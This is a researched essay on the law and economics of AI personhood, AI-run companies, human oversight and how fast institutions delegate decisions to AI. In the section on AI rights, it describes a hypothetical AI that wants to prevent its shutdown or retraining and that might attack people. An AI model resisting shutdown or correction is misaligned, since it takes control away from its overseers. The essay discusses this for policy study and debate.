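*H. B. No. 469*, a bill before the Ohio General Assembly, would bar AI systems from owning any property and void any appointment of an AI as a company's officer, director or manager. Assets that an AI generates would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The owner or user would be liable for harm it causes, even if the system was sold as "aligned." The bill had two committee hearings in late 2025 and was still pending in June 2026.

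The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws of this kind. The count includes North Dakota, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person." Tennessee's status is less clear. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed a bill excluding AI from personhood, but The Regulatory Review still listed the state's bill as pending two months later.

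Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March. Its sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents such as car crashes (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). But the state enacted very little AI regulation, and by June the sponsor was hoping to revive some of his ideas (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Democratic legislator in Kentucky announced a similar proposal in September, so the idea isn't confined to conservatives.

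The Regulatory Review objects that these laws are premature and too categorical, because research on AI cognition is still producing results. This is a fair criticism of Ohio's bill, which declares AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes. But a legislature could forbid AI to own property without taking a position on whether it can feel.

### The shell company

An AI may not need to be a legal person if it can control a company, which already is one. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law on limited liability companies (LLCs) makes this possible. Someone forms an LLC, puts money into it, and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. Then she resigns as its only member. The company keeps the money and is still bound to follow the program, but it has no human owner. Idaho's ban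 on AI personhood wouldn't obviously apply, because the legal person is the company.

The main reply is that legislators wrote these statutes for companies with members. The uniform act that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern thinks a carefully written agreement could get around such rules, and two companies might also do so by owning each other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer answers that Bayern misreads the statutes and that courts wouldn't accept his reading.

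Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, Government Technology reported. But in Bayern's scenario, a human starts the company and then leaves. Nay, her co-author on *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), had argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge.

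Their article proposes allowing such companies openly, as an experiment. An AI agent would manage each Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, and a single "member" would own it. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention." The owner must keep enough capital in the company and be able to shut the agent down. In return, she isn't liable for the company's debts unless she fails to fund it or uses it for fraud or willful lawbreaking.

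The owner doesn't have to be human, however. The draft allows another Delaware company to be the member, and only companies can apply for its 30-month trial. An individual must act as the point of contact, but that person needn't own anything or make business decisions. The chain of responsibility can therefore run through several companies before it reaches a human, and it may not reach one.

Limited liability also weakens the owner's reason to watch the AI. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many. Suppose a company has $10 million and runs 1,000 AI agents. If one of them does $5 million of damage, the victim can recover all of it. If the owner instead sets up 1,000 companies,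 each with one agent and $10,000, the victim can recover only 0.2% of the loss.

Zucca adds that many of these companies would run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once. Insurers then couldn't rely on most of their clients causing no harm in any given year. The model's developer is best placed to prevent the defect but, under current rules, bears only a small part of the cost.

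Delaware's draft would set a minimum capital requirement to keep companies from being underfunded, but Zucca's argument implies that a requirement for each company loses its effect when owners can create more companies. Ohio's bill would let victims pursue a parent company if they could prove that it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

### The human who only signs

The law can also keep people responsible by requiring a person to take part in the decision itself. The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding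 their output and stopping them. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Even where the law requires human oversight, the human may approve whatever the machine recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They often defer to bad recommendations, and when they overrule the algorithm, they often make the decision worse. He also thinks the policies do harm, because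 the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system.

Experiments suggest that better AI could make this problem worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), had 181 recruiters assess job applications with the help of AI of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI spent less time and effort, followed its recommendations more readily and judged the applications less accurately than those with worse AI. In a later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy making hiring or lending decisions were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that didn't.

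High caseloads add to the difficulty. A reviewer who handles 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If AI increases the caseload tenfold and the employer hires no more reviewers, she has 12 seconds. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to adopt a "sandwich" structure, in which people set the goals, machines do the work, and a shrinking layer of people takes responsibility for the result.

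The people in that layer may end up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," taking the blame for a system they had little power to control. This would still satisfy a law that requires a responsible human.

Skeptics can fairly respond that these studies tested people on many similar decisions, where attention inevitably drops. Someone who approves three large investments a year, with good advice and the authority to refuse, is in a better position. Green would keep human judgment. His proposal would demand much more than a signature, because agencies would have to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they use the algorithm, and submit that evidence to public review.

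### Competition between governments

Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Most of them operate mainly elsewhere. American courts usually let the state where a company was formed decide who may run it, so it isn't clear that Ohio's ban on AI managers would apply to a Delaware AIC that sells to people in Ohio.

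Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez use this competition as an argument for their plan. They warn that if the United States offers no home for AI-run companies, the business will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. But any government could use the same reasoning to justify looser rules than its competitors have.

Argentina may be the first test. President Javier Milei's government has sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations" that would not need human shareholders. The bill offers them limited liability and tax breaks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall'AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026). Experts interviewed by Pessarini (2026) warned that the country could become a "laboratory of artificial impunity."

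Even this bill keeps some people involved. The most autonomous type of company would still need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). The promoter's liability protects the first creditors better than Delaware's draft does, but it doesn't put the promoter in charge of what the company does years later.

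So far the race to the bottom is mostly a prediction. Argentina's plan was still a bill in September, and nobody had introduced Delaware's in the legislature by November 19. Delaware also faces pressure from Congress. In October, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer wrote to the state's governor to demand documents about the plan, TechSpot reported in *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). A government that can't control where a company is formed can still set conditions for selling to its residents, as the EU does with its AI Act.

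### Would people be safer if AI had rights?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, think the safeguard could be dangerous. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them.

They have in mind AI with goals that differ from ours. People would want to switch it off or retrain it, and it would want to prevent them. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking then pays better whatever the other side does. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

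Now suppose they can trade, and trade is worth another 3 to each. Peace then brings each side 6, so neither gains by breaking it. But an AI won't do much work for pay that its owner can confiscate, so Salib and Goldstein want it to have enforceable rights. A right not to be mistreated wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't create anything to trade.

Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (a payoff of 1 rather than 0). The gains from trade may also shrink. In Restrepo's model, human work eventually contributes almost nothing compared with what compute produces. If trade with people were worth only 1 to the AI, peace would bring it 4, and it would again be tempted to attack. The rights would then protect people best while AI still needs human work, which is when people already have leverage.

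Property rights for AIs would also legalize the process that people worried about gradual disempowerment describe. An AI that can save and reinvest could gain a growing share of the economy without attacking anyone. Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until they become a "rights monster" that disempowers people.

Other critics fear that giving AIs rights would make it harder to justify shutting down a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) name Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among these critics, and reply that American law already balances one party's rights against another's safety. They think it would allow a reversible suspension, which preserves the system's stored state, in almost every case that matters, though permanent deletion might be harder to justify. This is a good answer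 about emergencies, but it helps less against a slow accumulation of wealth. An AI may never look dangerous enough to suspend, and once it has accumulated enough wealth, suspending it could disrupt much of the economy.

### Who decides at Andon Market

An AI can do much of the work of running a shop without having any rights. Quinn reports that at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees. Luna owns nothing, and the profits belong to the business behind the shop, which a customer with a complaint can sue.

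Legal ownership is useful because a government can tax capital that has a legal owner and a court can seize it, so the faster growth of AI-run capital wouldn't by itself take wealth out of human hands. The shop's owners can also close it or replace Luna at any time.

But they have little reason to if Luna runs the shop better than they would. Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require control by a natural person, registration of AI systems, and decisions that a court can read. Ohio's bill would deny Luna the title of manager and require its owners to maintain "proper oversight." The owners could give the title to an employee, have her look over Luna's decisions each morning, and keep stocking whatever Luna picks.

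## Does AI spread slowly enough for society to adjust?

Few businesses have given an AI system as much control as Andon Market has. Some skeptics expect this to stay true for a long time, because a technology changes society only as fast as people reorganize their work around it. If they are right, the competitive pressure in premise 3 of the gradual disempowerment argument builds slowly, because a company doesn't lose ground to AI-run rivals until someone works out how to have AI run a company.

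The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI spreads slowly enough for society to adjust in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean trivial.

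### Four speed limits

The essay divides a technology's diffusion, its path from the laboratory to the economy, into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, and people and firms adopt them. Organizations then change their structure, rules and habits to take advantage of the products, which usually takes much longer.

Invention, product development and adoption are each slowed by different things. Invention depends on computing power and on researchers' willingness to try unfashionable ideas. Products have to be shown to work in the real world, which takes longest in high-stakes uses. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could improve them only by putting them on roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Adoption takes time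 because people have to learn what a product is good for, and much of what an organization knows isn't written down where an AI could read it.

Electrification illustrates the last stage. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

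So a breakthrough in the laboratory speeds up only the first stage. Suppose the four stages took 5, 5, 10 and 20 years, one after another. If invention became instantaneous, the total would fall from 40 years to 35. (In reality the stages overlap, and better AI might shorten the later ones too.)

### Specifying and supervising

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that once AI can perform most tasks, human work will increasingly consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines that make them. Control would then stay with people and organizations.

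They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can reach, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically, rather than having a person approve every decision. They agree that such a person tends to approve everything without checking, or else the company loses to a less careful rival. For example, a company might let its purchasing system spend $10,000 without asking, but have it shut down if orders suddenly rise tenfold. A manager would then step in only a few times a year, but could still change what the system does.

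The earlier discussion of new tasks covers whether enough of these jobs will exist. Here it matters more whether companies will keep the controls on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will mostly ensure that they do, because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes, and that regulation can require controls where market forces are not enough.

### How far AI has spread

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI use "in any business function," which immediately raised the figure. The old wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's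 *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

On the new wording, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half of US businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2029. The share is higher among large firms, averaging 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees, according to a chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September, but its data come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers aren't a representative sample.

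Narayanan and Kapoor say that the speed of AI adoption shouldn't be measured by how many people use AI at all, though by that measure it is spreading much faster than electricity did. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.

Later surveys also find wide but shallow use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26 said AI hadn't changed how many people they employed, and the rest were split about evenly between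 increases and cuts. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* found in early 2026 that even among social scientists, 81% of whom had tried chatbots in their research, only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code on their own.

These figures support the skeptics, but hours of use can understate how much people delegate to AI. Hours are a reasonable measure of how deeply someone uses a chatbot. However, a manager who hands an entire process to an agent may spend only ten minutes a week on AI, less than a colleague who uses it to polish emails. As agents improve, hours of human use could stay low while people make fewer and fewer decisions.

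### What happened to software

Software engineering is the hardest test for the normal-technology view because AI is unusually good at it, developers have adopted AI quickly, and few regulations restrict its use. If capability alone could transform a profession, it should have transformed software engineering by now.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They measured output at successive stages, from individual changes to the code (commits) to finished versions that users can install (releases).

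| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all types of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The pattern continues outside GitHub. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that neither can replace the other at all. If the two matter equally at a given stage, this implies

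output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is the human effort at this one. Both start at 1. If A doubles and H doesn't change, output rises by 21%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. (The equal weights are an assumption to keep the example simple.)

But the formula also implies that output would double if AI took over enough of the reviewing to double H as well. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer expects AI to ease some of the later bottlenecks, such as approvals that require no technical or institutional knowledge. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and its count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains. The 30% figure therefore applies to one period, and it may understate what developers gained even then.

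Other studies suggest that some of the extra code creates more work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reviews research that found that open-source teams using AI contributed more but also had to coordinate more, and that an initial gain in speed came with a lasting increase in code complexity.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI reduces the work of executing, but that better models alone won't automate deciding or delivering. They also doubt stories of AI-driven layoffs. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February, its founder cited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure.

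Since March 2025, New York has asked employers whether AI contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Employers may have reasons not to report AI's role, and layoff reports don't count people whom companies never hired. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI mainly affects jobs by slowing hiring, which fits the Stanford payroll data on young workers.

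### Which predictions are holding up

The 2025 essay's predictions about AI's abilities have been less accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to leave people far behind in few real-world cognitive tasks, as it has in chess. They thought humans were limited mostly by speed, which seldom matters. Mathematics now looks like a clear exception. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams recounts that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. He adds that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

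The essay also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that both predictions are failing. It cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and an experiment in which a model with personal information about its opponents won most debates against people. Matching the best forecasters isn't the same as beating them, but the projection makes the first prediction doubtful. The second still hasn't been properly tested, since losing a debate doesn't harm the loser's interests.

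The claim that AI's effects don't follow directly from its abilities has held up better. Besides the software results, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for the years to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate," but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly got even the direction wrong, which he conceded.

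### The exception for self-improving AI

In that 2025 guide, they argued that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, a more capable model would still need customers, permits and test results.

In a later version, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity." Such a discontinuity could result from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. He still doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

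In September, Narayanan went further and argued that human bottlenecks are desirable. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He wrote that people needn't take part in every task as long as the process has enough points where they can understand and redirect it. Full recursive self-improvement could remove those points, so he wants governments to regulate closed-loop AI research, in which AI builds its successor without people. He thinks this is a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses.

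Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, but there are signs of progress toward it. Williams reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. By contrast, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents did open-ended AI research and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Both findings can be right, because open-ended research lacks the clear scoring that benchmarks rely on. Even if AI can't write a good paper, it may still speed up its developer's progress.

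The exception also shows a weakness in the original argument about market forces. The more AI speeds up other work, the more a company gains by removing the people who keep AI under control. Suppose a research project takes nine days of execution and one day of human decisions. Skipping the human day makes the project about 11% faster, which may not be worth the risk. If AI cuts the execution to a tenth of a day, the project takes 1.1 days, and skipping the human day makes it 11 times as fast.

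Some researchers already recommend letting AI do work with measurable results without waiting for people. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust a training setup overnight, and it found improvements he had missed in months of tuning by hand. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he concluded, "You have to remove yourself as the bottleneck." Lermen warns in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automated research would produce too much information, too fast, for people to oversee.

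Narayanan's call for regulation is therefore a substantive part of the framework, because he no longer relies on companies to keep control out of self-interest where control matters most.

### A delay or a different outcome?

Critics think electricity is the wrong comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* instead compares AI to smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off in years rather than decades. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, whereas people can use AI on computers and phones they already own. This is a good explanation of why so many firms have tried AI so quickly, but it doesn't account for the software results, where developers had the tools and still couldn't release much more software.

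In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) disputes the second half of the framework. Theahura argues that if AI can do everything better than people, it can also manage other AIs, and each new job this creates will go to AI as well. The argument assumes that whoever does a job better will get it, which comparative advantage and the law both give reason to doubt. But skeptics who expect people to keep supervising AI need a reason that holds even if AI could do the supervising.

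Slow diffusion by itself only postpones disempowerment. Suppose organizations hand AI 5% of their remaining decisions each year. People would still make about 60% of the decisions after 10 years, but only 8% after 50. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, argues more generally that their best arguments show at most that believers in superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

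Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a world with AI much more advanced than today's, but on what comes after that, they write, "We do not know." They also leave out military AI. A person could accept everything in the essay and still expect gradual disempowerment later in the century, since it needs no sudden jump.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give society valuable time, but they don't want to keep every source of delay. They criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and they want to know how to make drug testing faster. Each of these reforms may be sensible by itself, but together they would shorten the decades that the skeptics are counting on for society to adjust.

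## Are hospitals, courts, governments and armies holding back on delegation?

Formal rules slow change in many institutions, just as they slow drug trials. A hospital needs licensed doctors and approved equipment, a court has to follow its own procedure, and a welfare agency can act only within a statute. Skeptics can argue that people in institutions like these make the decisions that matter most for human control. If so, companies could automate their sales departments for years before AI had much influence over who goes to prison or to war, and governments would have time to write rules.

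Narayanan and Kapoor make the factual part of this argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had compiled about 50 ways organizations make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They think safety is a major reason for this. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

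This is good evidence that institutions are slow to adopt complicated models, but weaker evidence that they are slow to delegate, because a simple formula can also influence who gets bail.

### What radiologists still sign

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at their tasks within ten years. CheXNet, a model released the following year, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 employers had 1,470 vacancies open for more than 60 days. US radiology residency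 programs offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, according to the trade publication Dark Daily.

Hospitals have many approved AI tools to choose from. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorized 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, including 331 that year. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of them, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. But almost all of these radiology tools assist a radiologist instead of replacing her reading of the scan. As of June 2026, the FDA didn't appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

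Doctors keep the final decision largely because of money and law. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal. Malpractice insurers have also set strict limits, Dark Daily reports. A system that works alone must pass extra tests, such as whether it stops itself when an image is too poor to read. A hospital that let software issue reports without a physician's read would lose fees and take on risk.

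Liability is a strong check on delegation because it works even if no one foresees how AI will change society. A hospital's lawyer only has to worry about being sued over a missed tumor. But liability favors whoever makes fewer mistakes, and software could come to make fewer than doctors do. If radiologists missed 10 cancers in 10,000 scans and software missed 5, a patient whose doctor missed her cancer could argue that the hospital was negligent not to use the software. Fear of such lawsuits would then speed up delegation.

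The employment figures are also weak evidence of who makes the decisions. Radiologists consult with other doctors and perform procedures, and an aging population needs more scans, so their numbers could keep growing even if AI did most of the reading. Hospitals with unfilled radiology jobs also have a reason to want software that can work without radiologists, though skeptics cite those vacancies as proof that radiologists are still needed.

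In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certification for AI that closes breast-screening cases on its own (Constantin 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). European screening programs read every mammogram twice. Vara's system reports the ones it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate doesn't cover patients with symptoms, and Vara's headline study tested a different way of using the system. But the effect could be large, because the company says about 97% of screening images turn out to be normal. If AI cleared 60 of every 100 mammograms and radiologists read the other 40 twice, they would do 80 readings instead of 200.

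American regulators haven't gone that far. In June the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but isn't an authorization, to an Aidoc product that would draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace a great many radiologists. An AuntMinnie opinion piece, *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, disputes this but reports that about half of US radiologists now use AI in some way.

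Congress has exempted some medical software from FDA review, including programs for hospital administration and some that advise doctors and let them check the basis for the advice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA has recently loosened its guidance on advisory software.

### Courts and their clerks

American lawyers adopted AI much faster than hospitals let it work alone. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share who reported using it rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which someone had submitted material made up by AI to a court, often citations to cases that don't exist.

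Courts responded fairly quickly. California's chief justice set up a task force in May 2024, and any state court that allowed generative AI had to have a policy on its use by mid-December 2025. In July 2025 the federal judiciary issued interim guidance that allows judges and their staff to experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases.

That same month, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including quotations that were not in the sources. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, against the judge's policy, and that one of Wingate's law clerks had drafted using Perplexity, an AI search tool. They said both orders had gone out before the usual checks.

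Skeptics can point out that the adversarial system worked as it should in the two cases, since lawyers noticed the errors and the judges withdrew the orders. But the lawyers could catch a false quotation by looking it up. If a clerk's chatbot produced an accurate draft that gave one side's argument more weight than the judge otherwise would have, nobody outside the chambers would know.

Companies can also settle disputes outside the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no live testimony. The AI drafts a decision and a human arbitrator reviews it. If businesses find this quicker and cheaper than suing, AI could handle a growing share of commercial disputes even if the courts' rules don't change.

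### Advice to the president

Governments have quickly adopted AI for office work. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to the whole federal executive branch for a year at $1 per agency. Staff who had been using chatbots informally could soon use them with permission. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot to draft and summarize documents, and participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day.

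These are mostly routine tasks, but AI can also do work that shapes policy. Furman estimated in November 2026 that about ten people with AI could do most of what a White House economic staff of 35 once did, though the chair, who briefs the president and testifies to Congress, would still have to be a person. He also thinks most junior staff at the National Economic Council, which manages the policy process, have safer jobs than even some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers, because the junior staff spend their time building coalitions and getting policies implemented.

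People would therefore still make the decisions, but AI would do most of the analysis behind them. An adviser who works out what each option would cost has a lot of influence over which one the president picks. Licensing rules and malpractice liability, which slow delegation in radiology, don't apply to policy memos. However, Furman's figure is an estimate of what AI could do, and doesn't show that the White House has delegated this work.

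### Where rivals set the pace

In defense, the pressure to keep up with rivals discourages delay. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would spread autonomous and robotic systems through the US armed forces. He called this "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history," according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026).

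The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating it requires legislation, the kind of procedural check that skeptics count on. But the two officials who signed the memo wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

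Diplomats have been slower. On November 21, after more than a decade of talks, countries at a UN weapons conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons, with a deadline of 2028. Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement doesn't settle whether the rules will be binding, and any country can block a decision because the convention works by consensus.

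An army can add drones without letting machines choose whom to kill, because people can pilot the drones remotely. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in combat in only a few places so far. Commanders also have reason to be cautious, since a weapon that misidentifies its target may hit their own troops.

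But requiring human approval takes many officers when attacks are fast. Suppose 100 drones attack within five minutes and an officer needs 20 seconds to approve each shot. One officer can approve 15 shots, so the defenders need seven officers, and against 1,000 drones they need 67. An army that lets software fire without approval needs none. Each side may prefer that people approve every shot on both sides, but neither wants to be the only one that waits. Armies also have more to lose than hospitals if they adopt AI more slowly than their competitors, since a hospital may lose some money but an army could lose a war.

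Liability does little to discourage armies from delegating to AI. American law exempts the government from damages claims over combat activities in wartime, so the military doesn't face the pressure from insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers that it would in medicine.

### Can the rules arrive in time?

Suppose an institution delegates 2% of its decisions today, and that this share doubles every d years. After t years the share is

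2% × 2^(t/d)

If the share of work delegated to AI starts at 2% and doubles every year, it passes 50% in about 4.6 years, and a rule that takes six years to write is finished after AI has taken over nearly everything. If doubling takes three years, the share is only 8% when the rule is finished. The rule is finished before the share reaches 50% only if doubling takes longer than about 15 months.

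(Growth usually slows as it approaches a ceiling. If what doubles each year is the ratio of delegated decisions to the rest, AI reaches 50% after 5.6 years, which is still slightly ahead of the rule.)

A delay of six years is realistic, as the FDA's rules for updating AI devices show. In 2019 the agency proposed letting manufacturers plan certain updates in advance, so that they wouldn't need a new review for each one. Congress authorized this in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in August 2025. California's courts were much faster, taking about 19 months from task force to deadline.

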